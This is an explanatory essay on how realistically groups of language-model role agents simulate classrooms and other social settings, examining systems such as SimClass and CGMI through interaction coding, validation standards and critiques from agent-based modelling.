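# How realistically do groups of language-model agents behave when they play students, teachers and other people?

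## What is simulated, and what "realistic" can mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. If the text introduces the next speaker as a shy ten-year-old in a mathematics lesson, the continuation will usually sound something like one. Since about 2023, researchers have used this to simulate people interacting, such as pupils and teachers in a classroom, patients and doctors, or users of a social network. They read the transcripts or count things in them, and often report that the result looks like human social life. Whether it does depends partly on the systems and partly on what "realistic" means, and researchers use the word in very different ways.

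### How a language model comes to play a pupil

A *role agent* is a language model instructed to act as a particular person. The instructions are written in ordinary prose. One part states the role and the task ("You are a pupil in this class. Reply to the teacher in a sentence or two"). Another part, the *persona*, describes the person's character, background and ability, and perhaps a specific confusion, such as mixing up area and perimeter. A program sends the model these instructions and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next turn. The program adds that turn to the conversation and calls the model again for the next speaker.

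In the simplest systems, the model carries nothing over from one call to the next except what the program puts back in the prompt, so any difference between pupils has to come from a few lines of description and the record of what each has already said. Those few lines may not change the model's behaviour much. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) lists this kind of role-play as a cheap way to simulate a learner, but gives as its weakness that the model's prior (roughly, what it would tend to write anyway) dominates the behaviour.

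A single model commonly plays every role. *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SimClass, a classroom simulation in which GLM-4 wrote the lines of a teacher, a teaching assistant and four classmates: the Class Clown, the Deep Thinker, the Note Taker and the Inquisitive Mind. Real university students joined in by typing. The classmates represent general types of student rather than particular people, and each is meant to help the human learner. Even the Class Clown is supposed to help the teacher bring the class back on course when the learner gets distracted.

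Many systems surround the model with *cognitive modules* for memory, reflection and planning, which consist mostly of extra text and extra calls to the model. A memory module records what happened and later retrieves the entries relevant to the current situation. A reflection module has the model generalise from the stored entries ("fractions usually go wrong for me"). A planning module has the model set out some steps before it produces any behaviour. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) reviews several systems, including Agent4Edu, which simulates students doing exercises. Agent4Edu first records an observation as a bare fact and promotes it to short-term or long-term memory only when later events reinforce it. It also has a corrective form of reflection, used when the agent's action differs from what the actual student did.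 The best-known template for such designs is Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. CGMI puts memory, reflection and planning into a simulated classroom, according to *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

An *agent society* is a group of role agents that interact over time in a shared setting. It needs a rule for who goes next. Two speakers can simply alternate. With six, the program can follow a fixed order, compare scores for how ready each simulated person is to speak, or leave the choice to a *helper agent*, which plays no person and only runs the scene. SimClass has a hidden helper agent called the manager. At step *t*, the manager receives the class state S_t, which contains the teaching material covered so far, the dialogue so far and the list of roles. It returns a pair (a_t, f_t), where a_t is the agent that acts next and f_t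 is what that agent does, such as present the current script, turn to the next page or join the discussion. The program carries out the action and waits for a set time. The manager chooses again when the human learner types something or the time runs out. The manager therefore determines when a classmate such as the Inquisitive Mind asks a question, and the classmate's persona supplies only the words.

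With this many parts, it is hard to see which ones matter, so researchers use *ablation*, which means removing one component, running the system again and comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues built three versions of SimClass on another model, GPT-4V, and had 48 university students use them. One version was complete, one had no classmates, and one had neither classmates nor any way for the learner to interrupt the teacher's lecture. An ablation like this shows what a part contributes within the system. It can't by itself show that the system resembles a real class, because a component may change the transcripts a lot without making them more human.

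### Simulated students before language models

Researchers wanted simulated pupils long before they could build ones that held a conversation. Testing a new way of teaching on real children takes money, consent and willing schools, and some pupils drop out. A novice teacher can also make mistakes with a simulated pupil without harming a real one. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses for a simulated student: practice for teachers, a partner whom a learner can teach or work with, a source of data, and a first test of questions and materials.

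SimStudent, a system discussed in *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015), learns skills such as algebra from a tutor. For example, if it is given the equation 2x = 8 and has no rule that applies, it requests a demonstration, and the tutor enters "divide 2". From this it induces a rule that specifies which operation reproduces the step and where on the screen to find the numbers for it. After some yes-or-no feedback, it also learns when the rule applies.

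Such a program can make the same mistakes as beginners. Suppose the tutor shows that "subtract 5" is a good next step for 3x + 5 = 7. A learner who notices the 5 but not the plus sign before it may then subtract 2 from both sides of 4x − 2 = 5, as beginners often do. Koedinger and colleagues trained several copies of SimStudent on an algebra tutoring program and compared their errors with the logs of real students. Copies that started with weak, general-purpose knowledge learned more slowly but predicted the students' errors much better. Copies that started with strong knowledge of the subject almost never made the kinds of mistake that students commonly make.

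Betty's Brain reversed the usual roles by having middle-school pupils teach science to an agent called Betty. The pupils drew a causal map, in which an arrow might lead from deforestation to the amount of heat the earth traps, and Betty answered questions by following chains of arrows. As Biswas, Segedy and Bunchongchit (2015) explain in *From Design to Implementation to Practice a Learning by Teaching System*, the agent could reason only with what the pupil had taught it, so a wrong answer pointed to a gap or a mistake in the pupil's map.

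In both programs, one can look up why the simulated learner knows something or gets it wrong, but each subject took a great deal of work by hand, and conversation was narrowly limited. Language models can talk about any subject without that work, but they already know the algebra a simulated novice is supposed to be learning. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when people learn by teaching an agent that stays too competent, they may stop explaining and checking, and just accept its answers.

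Older work often lacked formal validation too. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite a systematic review covering 2010 to 2019, which found that almost half of the studies with simulated learners did not formally validate them.

### Counting classroom talk

To compare a simulated lesson with a real one, researchers need something to count. A common instrument is the Flanders Interaction Analysis System (FIAS), developed around 1960 by the American education researcher Ned Flanders. An observer follows the lesson and records one of ten numbered categories, typically every three seconds. Kennedy (1969), in *The Effectiveness of Two Interaction Analysis Instructional Modules Within an Inservice Setting*, gives the categories as follows.

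| Number | Category | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts feeling | Teacher, indirect |
| 2 | Praises or encourages | Teacher, indirect |
| 3 | Accepts or uses a pupil's ideas | Teacher, indirect |
| 4 | Asks a question | Teacher, indirect |
| 5 | Lectures | Teacher, direct |
| 6 | Gives directions | Teacher, direct |
| 7 | Criticises or justifies authority | Teacher, direct |
| 8 | Responds to the teacher | Pupil |
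| 9 | Initiates talk | Pupil |
| 10 | Silence or confusion | Neither |

"Indirect" talk tends to draw pupils in and "direct" talk tends to restrict what they can say. If n₁ stands for the number of times the observer wrote 1, and so on, three measures follow:

- Teacher talk share = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₇) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₀)
- Indirect-to-direct ratio = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄) / (n₅ + n₆ + n₇)
- Pupil initiation ratio = n₉ / (n₈ + n₉)

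One example is a real 45-minute demonstration lesson, coded in *Analyzing Teacher–Student Verbal Interaction in Elementary Chinese Comprehensive Class* (2025), in which an experienced teacher taught Chinese to eight foreign beginners. The teacher accounts for 402 of the tallies, the students for 371, and silence or confusion for 126, so the teacher talk share is about 45 per cent. The indirect-to-direct ratio is 0.60 because the teacher lectured and directed more than she asked or praised. The students responded 231 times and initiated 140 times, so the initiation ratio is 0.38.

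The treatment of silence matters more than one might expect. Kennedy divides by all ten categories. Zhang and colleagues leave silence out, because it is hard to define in an online chat. If one leaves it out of the Chinese lesson too, the teacher's share rises from 45 to 52 per cent without a word of the lesson changing. (The other two measures don't involve silence and stay as they are.)

FIAS has two limitations that matter for simulations. It records the kind of talk but not its content, so a pupil's answer counts as an 8 whether it is right, wrong or something no child would say. It also puts all pupils' talk into the same two categories, so a class where everyone speaks now and then can get the same figures as a class where one pupil does almost all the talking.

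A second measure, IRF (initiation, response, feedback), describes how turns follow one another. A teacher initiates by asking, "What is seven times eight?", a pupil responds, "Fifty-four", and the teacher gives feedback: "Nearly. Try seven times seven first." Much classroom talk follows this pattern, and an analyst can check how often a simulated lesson does too and what tends to come in the third turn.

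### Five standards of realism

The easiest standard to test is *believability*, which means that a judge reads the simulated behaviour and finds it human-like. The test does not require a record of real people, although a careful test will include one. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), four education experts read 100 sets of three replies, each set answering a single tutor message. One reply came from a real student on a Chinese question-and-answer platform and the other two came from simulators. Without being told which was which, the experts picked the reply that seemed most authentic. They picked the real student's reply 42.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing.

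That is a good result for the simulators, but it means that more than half the time the experts passed over the one reply a student had written. The test is flawed because it measures how well a reply fits an expert's idea of a student, which real students evidently don't always fit. Some researchers now use a language model as the judge, but *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether models can identify simulated students as well as people can, or whether their judgments correlate with more reliable measures.

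The remaining standards all require *human reference data*, which are records of real people in the same situation. They concern *fidelity*, the measured agreement between the simulation and those records. The invented example below shows how the standards differ, using the number of times each of five pupils speaks in a lesson.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ema | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
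| Real class | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulation A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulation B | 0 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Simulation A meets the standard that *averages match*, because its pupils speak four times each on average, as the real ones do. But in the real class Ana does most of the talking and Ema says nothing all lesson, while all five simulated pupils speak a moderate amount. A trainee teacher who practised on the simulation would never have to work out how to quiet a pupil like Ana or bring in one like Ema. FIAS might not detect this difference, because it counts pupil talk as a whole.

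Simulation B meets the stricter standard that *distributions match*. It contains a twelve, a five, a two, a one and a zero, as the real class does. Koedinger and colleagues include a similar standard among their criteria for a model of student thinking, which is that common errors and strategies should occur as often as they do among real students. Matching distributions is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to know how hard a test question is, for example, needs the right proportion of wrong answers but doesn't need to know which students give them.

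But Simulation B gives the twelve turns to Chloe, who is nearly silent in real life. Under the standard that *individuals match*, the simulated Chloe has to behave like the real one. To test this, researchers need records of particular people to compare with the simulated output for the same people. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* makes this comparison for single turns in tutoring conversations, checking what the simulated student writes against what the real student wrote.

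Suppose a third simulation reproduces the top row exactly, pupil by pupil, and the teacher then stops taking volunteers and calls on everyone in turn. In the real class the counts even out. If the simulated Ana still speaks twelve times and the simulated Ema not at all, the simulation has copied one lesson but can't be used to predict the next. The last standard is therefore that *the simulation responds to a change as people do*. It matters most for trying out a teaching method on simulated pupils before using it on real ones. According to Koedinger and colleagues, the best test is an experiment that randomly assigns real students to different forms of teaching and checks whether the form that worked better for simulated learners also works better for them. SimStudent, for instance, learned better from a mix of problem types than from one type at a time, so the experiment would check whether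 real students do too. Nobody had run such a follow-up for any of the examples they discuss. However, *TutorGym* (2025) credits several of the earlier, rule-learning simulations with having predicted experimental results.

The five standards are ordered from least to most demanding, but meeting one doesn't always mean meeting those below it. A simulation that matches every individual also matches the distribution and the average, but it may not be believable, because even a perfect copy of a real pupil can seem odd to an expert. The response to a change is also partly separate, because a simulation could get the direction of an effect right for the class as a whole while getting most of the individual pupils wrong.

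Researchers disagree about which of these standards a simulation has to meet before anyone should rely on it. Some think role agents already reproduce human interaction, so they can be used now to study or train people. Sceptics hold that resemblance is not evidence, because a model that has learned from human writing will produce human-sounding talk whether or not anything in the simulation works the way people do. A third view, which Yuan and colleagues develop for simulated students, is that validity depends on the use, so researchers have to say what a simulation is for before asking whether it is realistic enough.

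## The view that role agents already behave like a class

The people most confident that role agents already behave like a class are those who build simulated classrooms. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made the case early and explicitly in *CGMI* (Configurable General Multi-Agent Interaction). They had one language model play a teacher and five pupils through three lessons on quadratic equations, and concluded that the teaching, the curriculum and the students' performance "closely mirror real classroom settings". Zhang and colleagues later argued that SimClass simulates classroom interaction patterns effectively. *EduVerse* (2025) and *AgentSchool* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) present newer simulations of the same general kind.

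In CGMI, Shi and colleagues argue that the faults that make a bare language model play a pupil badly can be fixed. The model forgets its character as the conversation gets longer, which is called persona drift, so they give the pupils detailed characters and keep checking them. It gives generic answers because it has little expertise and no orderly way of using what has happened so far, so they give the teacher a memory and a stock of teaching skills. Several models left to talk among themselves also tend to repeat instructions, go round in circles or fail to stop, so they add a component to control the running order. Shi and colleagues think that, with these changes, the result looks like a lesson.

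The first remedy has some outside support. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) cites studies in which suitably prompted models gave reliable and valid personality scores that matched their assigned characters. But it also cites studies in which models' behaviour differed systematically from people's.

### How CGMI runs a lesson

Each pupil has a short written description and a *personality tree*. John is an athletic star, Emily an art prodigy, Ryan a social butterfly, Samantha a contemplator and Ying Zheng an academic enthusiast. The tree starts from the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait branches into five narrower characteristics scored from 1 to 5, which add up to a trait score between 5 and 25. Ryan's score on the first trait, for example, is 5 + 5 + 2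 + 5 + 2 = 19. The character sheets don't label the traits, but the first is apparently extraversion, because the two most solitary pupils, Samantha and Ying Zheng, score lowest on it.

To set up a pupil, the program goes through the tree, finishing each branch before starting the next, and gives the model the description and score at every point. Similar trees hold the pupils' learning styles (such as whether they prefer to try something out or think it over first) and the style of the teacher, Mrs. Smith.

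During the lesson, the program uses the tree to catch persona drift. It picks *m* broad traits at random and tests whether the agent still has them right. If so, it picks *m* of the narrower characteristics under those traits and tests them too. An agent that passes both rounds counts as remembering its character. If it makes a mistake in either, the program tells it the true values of everything selected. The second round is needed because a trait's total can stay the same while the scores under it change. Ryan's total would still be 19 if his five scores had drifted to 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The model can handle only so much text at once, and testing a sample uses less of that space than repeating the whole sheet.

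An agent that passes this test can report its scores but may not act on them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personas to 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared the models' self-reports with their behaviour. An agreeable persona strongly raised self-rated agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95, p < 0.001). But it made almost no difference to how often the models abandoned their own answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed (0.03, p = 0.67), although one would expect agreeable people to give way more often. The study didn't include the model behind CGMI or anything like a lesson, and a persona may well affect how a pupil talks more than it affects choices in a dilemma. Still, the result means that CGMI's memory test can't replace a test of behaviour.

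The cognitive modules borrow their structure from ACT* (Adaptive Control of Thought), a theory of human thinking that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1983. The theory distinguishes *declarative memory*, which holds facts, from *procedural memory*, which holds ways of doing things. A *working memory* connects both to the outside world. Shi and colleagues add a *skill library*, a store of specialist knowledge such as teaching techniques. If W(t) is what the agent has in working memory at time t, L is the skill library and a plus sign means putting texts together, then one cycle runs as follows:

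- M_d(t) = F_sum(P_cot + W(t)). The model summarises what happened, following an instruction such as "Summarize the class content sequentially". This is the declarative memory.
- M_p(t) = F_sum(P_coa + W(t)). It summarises the same material again under a different instruction, such as "Detail the pedagogical steps". This is the procedural memory.
- R(t) = F_ref(M_d(t) + L). It reflects on the facts with the help of the skill library.
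- P(t) = F_pla(M_p(t) + L). It makes a plan from the procedures, again with the library.
- ACT(t+1) = F_act(R(t) + P(t) + W(t)). It produces the agent's next action from the reflection, the plan and the working memory.

Suppose a pupil admits to being nervous. The first summary records this, the reflection is that the class needs encouragement, the plan adds a game, and Mrs. Smith's next lines follow from that. This is a sensible way to organise prompts, but it only loosely resembles human memory. In Anderson's theory, procedures are if-then rules that a person learns and applies faster with practice, whereas the two memories in CGMI are both summaries of the same events.

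Helper agents run the lesson. A user types in a topic, and a teaching assistant agent writes a plan, which goes to Mrs. Smith and to a supervisor agent. Mrs. Smith divides the plan into stages. The supervisor compares the plan with the state of the class and decides when to move on or end the lesson. A consistency checker looks at each role agent's character before its turn and corrects lapses. When Mrs. Smith puts a question to the whole class, a helper also scores every pupil's *willingness to speak*, in imitation of hands going up, and the scores guide the choice of who answers. (Shi and colleagues count three helper agents in their diagram of the system and four in their experiments. In the diagram, the consistency checker also does the willingness scoring, so the fourth may be a separate agent for that job.)

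The arrangement seems to have worked, in that the simulation completed three lessons on one topic with six speaking characters. This took real engineering, since Shi and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a 2023 model that is very weak by current standards. Nobody can repeat the simulation exactly, because OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of that model in September 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page.

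### Three lessons coded with FIAS

The main evidence that the lessons resemble real ones is an analysis with FIAS. Shi and colleagues hired two trained experts, who independently assigned each sentence to a category. Their results were consistent, though there is no figure for how often they agreed. The lessons covered the concept of a quadratic equation, methods of solving one, and applications. The percentages below are shares of all sentences, and the ratio in the last row is calculated from them.

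| | Concept | Methods | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teacher talk | 60.1% | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| Lecturing | 23.0% | 33.6% | 35.6% |
| Praise or encouragement | 19.1% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| Teacher questions | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Pupil responses | 28.6% | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Pupil initiation | 11.3% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Indirect-to-direct ratio | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

On these figures, the teacher does about 61 per cent of the talking, mostly by lecturing and directing, and the pupils still start some exchanges. Shi and colleagues call the variety of interaction "rich and consistent with actual teaching". They have a point at this level of detail, since Flanders's own rule of thumb was that teachers do about two-thirds of the talking in a classroom, and 61 per cent would not be surprising in a real mathematics lesson.

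But their table includes no real lesson, and they don't define how close a simulated lesson must come to count as a match. Teacher talk share is also easy to get right. In the real Chinese lesson described earlier, the teacher's share was 52 per cent, excluding silence. If 52 and 67 per cent are both normal, a simulation could fall between them and still be wrong about nearly everything else.

The row for teacher questions looks much less like a real class. The percentages almost exactly fit lessons of 283, 485 and 334 sentences, which would mean that Mrs. Smith asked only five questions in each. Questions make up 2 or 3 per cent of her talk. In *Study of Teachers' Language of Instruction Based on a Video*, Ye and Si (2011) filmed two algebra lessons for twelve- and thirteen-year-olds in Hangzhou, each with a different teacher, and coded them with categories based on Flanders's. Questions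 were the most common kind of teacher talk in both lessons. While the teachers worked through examples, questions made up 56 per cent of one teacher's talk and 69 per cent of the other's. Two lessons from one school are too few to set a standard for all teaching. Ye and Si also counted complete utterances, while the CGMI coders counted sentences, which could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

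Some real teachers do ask few questions. In *Application of Modified Flanders Interaction Analysis During Mathematics Lessons*, Aina Gbolade and colleagues (2025) observed ten mathematics teachers in Lagos, each for two lessons, and found that questions about the content took up 3.75 per cent of the time. The lessons were lecture-heavy, and the researchers criticise them for leaving students passive. The low share of questions in CGMI is somewhat similar, but the rest of the pattern differs. Praise took up 2.5 per cent of the time in Lagos, against 12 to 19 per cent of the sentences in CGMI, and students' responses took up 11 per cent of the time, against 20 to 29 per cent of sentences. Measuring by time and by sentence gives different results, but Mrs. Smith praises her pupils roughly ten times as often as she asks them a question. Her description calls her "strict but caring", so the model's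 training as an encouraging assistant is probably showing through in spite of the role.

The simulated class is also never silent or confused. The nine FIAS categories for talk add up to 100 per cent in all three lessons, and the table omits the category for silence or confusion. In Lagos, silence took up 1.5 per cent of the time and noise or confusion another 9 per cent. A program that prompts agents one at a time produces no pauses after difficult questions and no pupils talking over each other, unless someone builds these in.

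The coding therefore can't support the conclusion Shi and colleagues draw from it. Real lessons vary so much that the simulated ones may still be realistic by some standards. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of validity standards for simulated societies, would also rule the conclusion out, because it accepts a claim to reproduce human social behaviour only after direct comparison with real-world data or established benchmarks. Jinxin Shi, apparently the first author of CGMI, seems to have moved to a similar position. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-agent Interactive Modeling and Authenticity Evaluation for Classroom Teaching* that existing methods lack systematic evaluation of how authentic the interaction is, and they compare their own system with 50 real lessons.

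### Characters and memories in excerpts

For the second test, Shi and colleagues ran one lesson with personalities and one without. Without them, the five pupils sounded alike and often began with "I'm excited". With personalities, Ryan suggested a discussion with classmates, and Ying Zheng came across as a keen student. Emily called herself "considerably anxious" about quadratic equations at the start of the lesson, and midway through she still said she didn't know the subject well and might need time.

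The difference between the two lessons is plausible, since little but chance separates the pupils without their personas. The excerpts show that personas make the pupils distinguishable, and that at least one pupil stayed recognisably in character for a whole lesson, even though it ran on a model that Shi and colleagues say was prone to forgetting. That may be most of what the designer of a training exercise or a game wants.

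It is less clear how much of this is due to the tree. The lesson with personalities combined the scores, the random memory tests and the corrections, so a single line of description per pupil might have worked just as well. The researchers also chose the excerpts, and report neither a count over the whole transcript nor a reading by someone who didn't know which lesson was which.

The excerpts raise a further doubt, because the agents sometimes seem to restate their character descriptions. The phrase "passion for learning", quoted to show Ying Zheng's character in class, appears word for word in his character sheet. Emily introduces one remark with "Being an average student". Real pupils rarely describe themselves like this during a lesson. They show that they are keen by asking for a harder problem, or that they are lost by copying from a neighbour. An agent that restates its description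 is distinguishable and consistent, but some of that consistency comes only from paraphrasing the prompt.

Emily is a more interesting case because her written description doesn't mention mathematics. It describes her as creative, sensitive and expressive in her art, liable to neglect other subjects, and frustrated when her creative work goes badly. Her fear of mathematics first appears in the lesson. It may come from her scores, since her score on the fourth trait, apparently neuroticism, is the highest of the five pupils' (18, against 14 to 16). If so, the model did more than repeat her description, because it turned a number into a plausible fear and then kept to it. The lesson can't show whether a real artistic and rather anxious child would feel this way about quadratic equations.

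The third test, of Mrs. Smith's memory, also relies on excerpts. After Emily's nervous remark in the first lesson, Mrs. Smith reflects that Emily gets nervous about mathematics and that the class needs encouragement, and she plans games to reduce resistance. In the second lesson, Emily explains what one of the coefficients does to the graph, and Mrs. Smith is glad that Emily is "no longer afraid of mathematics". In the third, John asks for an example, and Mrs. Smith reflects that students sometimes need more examples and plans one about buying apples.

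So information from one lesson reaches the next and affects what the teacher says, which is what the modules are for. But there was no ablation to test whether the modules were needed. A Mrs. Smith without reflection and planning, or one who simply had the transcript of the previous lesson in her prompt, might have reassured Emily just as well. The excerpts also don't show that the plans improved. In the reflection on the second lesson, the model wrote that Mrs. Smith "effectively engages and motivates students", but it was judging teaching it had written itself.

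The two tests are also hard to combine. Shi and colleagues take Emily's anxiety throughout one lesson as evidence of a stable persona, and its absence by the next lesson as evidence that the teacher's memory works. Both interpretations could be right, since a person's temperament lasts while a particular fear can fade. But almost anything Emily does will look like a success unless we have some idea of how quickly a frightened pupil recovers, and under what kind of teaching. Records of real pupils could provide this.

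Another set of excerpts concerns questions to particular pupils. The teaching plan has a note that Mrs. Smith should challenge Ying Zheng with advanced problems and encourage him to explore other methods of solving equations. In the lesson, she asks him to explore different methods. This shows that the teacher agent followed an instruction from the helper agent, which matters for orderly lessons, but not that real teachers choose whom to ask in this way.

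### Who is willing to answer

The willingness-to-speak test is the only one in which Shi and colleagues compare two versions of the system numerically. For one question about the general form of a quadratic function, the helper rated Emily's willingness at 5, Ryan's and Ying Zheng's at 4, John's at 3 and Samantha's at 2. Shi and colleagues then counted how often the helper recommended each pupil during a complete lesson and compared this with random selection.

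| | John | Emily | Ryan | Samantha | Ying Zheng | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper's choice | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 28 |
| Random choice | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 28 |

They describe the scores as highly consistent with the pupils' characters. Emily is expressive and gets many turns, while Samantha is introverted and gets almost none. When turns are assigned at random, Emily gets only three, which in their view makes the lesson less rational.

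With 28 choices, chance alone can produce quite uneven numbers, as the bottom row shows. A chi-square test gives an idea of how uneven. If the helper had no preferences, each pupil would get 28 / 5 = 5.6 turns on average. One takes the difference between each actual number and 5.6, squares it, divides by 5.6, and adds up the results:

χ² = (1.6² + 3.4² + 0.4² + 4.6² + 2.4²) / 5.6 ≈ 7.4

With five pupils there are four degrees of freedom, and random choice would produce a value at least this large about 12 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.12). By the usual threshold of 5 per cent, the helper's choices aren't distinguishable from random ones. But the test covers any kind of unevenness, while the personas suggest something more specific about Samantha. Random choice would pick her at most once in 28 turns only about 1.5 per cent of the time. If Shi and colleagues predicted that result before they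 saw the numbers, it is reasonable evidence that the helper was avoiding her. Both calculations assume that the 28 choices were independent, which they may not have been.

The total is hard to reconcile with the FIAS coding, which implies about five teacher questions per lesson. Even if the helper had recommended every pupil for every question, there would be only 25 recommendations. Either the willingness count comes from a different lesson or the coders put many of Mrs. Smith's questions in other categories. In the second case, the comparison with real teachers above is too harsh on CGMI.

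If the helper kept the same proportions over a longer simulation of 280 choices, χ² would be about 74, which is too large to put down to chance. That would still not be evidence of realism, because the test is circular. The paper describes Samantha as introverted. The helper, which is a language model, uses this description to judge how willing she is to speak, and gives her a low score. The paper then compares the score with the description and finds that they agree. The test uses no data on real introverts, so it would have the same result even if introverted children turned out to put their hands up more than anyone else.

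The test does check whether the helper follows the character sheet, which a designer needs to know. But the agreement is looser than Shi and colleagues suggest. John has the highest score on what appears to be extraversion, 21, yet gets fewer turns than anyone except Samantha. Emily scores 17 and gets the most turns. The word "expressive" in her description refers to her artistic vision, and in the lessons she is the one frightened of mathematics. Her willingness score of 5 is defensible, since some anxious children do talk a lot and a good teacher may have won her over, but a 1 would have been equally defensible. Agreement with a persona is a weak test when the persona can justify either score.

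Circular checks of this kind are common. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews 35 language-model simulations of social behaviour and finds that 15 relied on subjective validation alone. In the worst cases, a model judged its own believability.

The builders could reasonably reply that a language model has learned what introverts do from human writing, so the helper's low score for Samantha draws on real knowledge about people. Caspi and colleagues (2006) found that students who spoke in class were more extraverted, more open to new experience and more emotionally stable than those who didn't, so a helper that gives few turns to an introvert is following a real tendency. But the same evidence suggests that a pupil with high neuroticism would speak less, and CGMI's helper gives the most turns to the pupil who seems to have the highest neuroticism.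 Caspi and colleagues also found that the differences disappeared online, where students who took part in the web-based side of their courses had much the same personalities as those who didn't. A rule that predicts willingness to speak from personality may therefore be about right for a classroom and wrong for a chat window, and the persona doesn't specify which of the two the helper is simulating.

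Willingness also depends on what the teacher does. Mundelsee, whose dissertation is on shy students, found that students raise their hands more and feel less anxious when a teacher has them think alone and then talk to a partner before anyone answers in front of the class. Shi and colleagues intend their helper to consider the state of the class as well as personality, so its scores might rise in the same situation. They could have checked this by running the same lesson with and without the partner stage and comparing the change with that in real students.

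## The view that resemblance is not evidence

The gaps in CGMI's tests are common in the field. Sceptics think they matter a great deal because language models sound human by default. If a bad simulation would also look realistic, looking realistic is very weak evidence that a simulation is good.

Several of these sceptics work in *agent-based modelling*, an older kind of simulation in which researchers give each agent a simple rule and see what the group does. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) set out worries about language-model agents for that community, though they also see potential in them.

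### An old problem gets worse

In Thomas Schelling's 1971 agent-based model, households move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and the town becomes segregated. The model shows one way segregation could arise, but not that real towns became segregated that way, because discriminatory lending could produce a similar map. Modellers also tended to choose rules that seemed sensible to them, and many models were hard to test when journals began to ask for tests against real data.

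Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, ask whether language models have solved this problem. The article is the published version of the review of 35 simulations mentioned earlier. They included simulations meant to reproduce human social behaviour in which several language-model agents affect one another, and left out CGMI because they classed it as a framework. Validation was mainly subjective in 22 of the 35 studies, and 15 of those used no other kind. For instance, people or a language model judged whether the behaviour was plausible, or the researchers argued that the outcome resembled a familiar social pattern. Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run, although another run of the same simulation can turn out differently.

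Proponents of this view ask only for *operational validity*, which means that a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. If the purpose is to study how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, researchers should check whether agents share posts as real users do. Many instead check whether the posts sound human, which has little to do with the question.

Larooij and Törnberg think language models make validation harder in several ways. Nobody can say exactly why a language model gave a particular answer, whereas anyone can read the rule that Schelling's agents follow. Language models also tend to be wordier and more polite than people, and to turn descriptions of social groups into stereotypes. They were also trained on social science research, so a simulated crowd that follows the majority may be reproducing a published experiment, a problem called contamination.

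Cost adds to the difficulty. In the article's example, 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps, so one run takes 100,000 calls to the model. At mid-2025 prices, that cost about $5 on a very cheap model and $100 on a better one. Varying two settings over ten values each, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, or $100,000 on the better model. The article gives half a million, apparently by mistake. A researcher can run Schelling's model that many times on a laptop.

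Defenders can reply that the older models were weakly validated too, and Larooij and Törnberg agree. They write that classic agent-based models often relied on informal arguments about plausibility, while about half of the newer studies use some objective, outside evidence, although a weakness of their review is that one person did all the coding. So it would be unfair to say that language models have made researchers more careless. But when researchers do compare the agents with human data, the match is often poor. In a simulation of Reddit by Yang and colleagues, the agents followed earlier likes and dislikes more than real users did. Researchers could also defend the older models as simple enough to understand.

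### Why richer agents can explain less

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, develop this point with the Bass diffusion model, a standard account of how a new product spreads. Let F(t) be the share of people who have adopted the product by time t. The share who newly adopt it is

f(t) = [p + q·F(t)] · [1 − F(t)]

Here p is the influence of advertising and the media, and q is the influence of people who already have the product. Suppose p = 0.01, q = 0.15 and each step is a year. At first nobody has the product, so 1 per cent of the population adopts it that year. Once half the population has it, yearly adoption is (0.01 + 0.075) × 0.5, or 4.25 per cent. At 90 per cent, it falls to 1.45 per cent because few people are left to adopt. Total adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve.

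In the agent-based version, each person draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 every year and adopts the product if the first is below p or the second is below q times the share of their neighbours who have it. If the curve rises too slowly in the middle, the modeller can increase q, which clearly means that people are influencing each other more.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing these people with 100 role agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. They didn't build the simulation, but they describe the decisions a modeller would face. A conversation lasts minutes and a step of the simulation lasts a year, so the modeller has to either let one chat represent a year of influence or generate years of small talk. A single chat would need a length limit and an instruction to stick to the product, which would make it less natural.

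Stony then has to decide whether to buy. The modeller could tell him to buy once enough of his friends have, but that would repeat the old rule and make the conversations unnecessary. For the conversations to determine his decision, Stony needs a memory of earlier years. His character also has to be firm enough that he doesn't give in when Novy mentions a demonstration they never saw, but flexible enough to change his mind over a decade.

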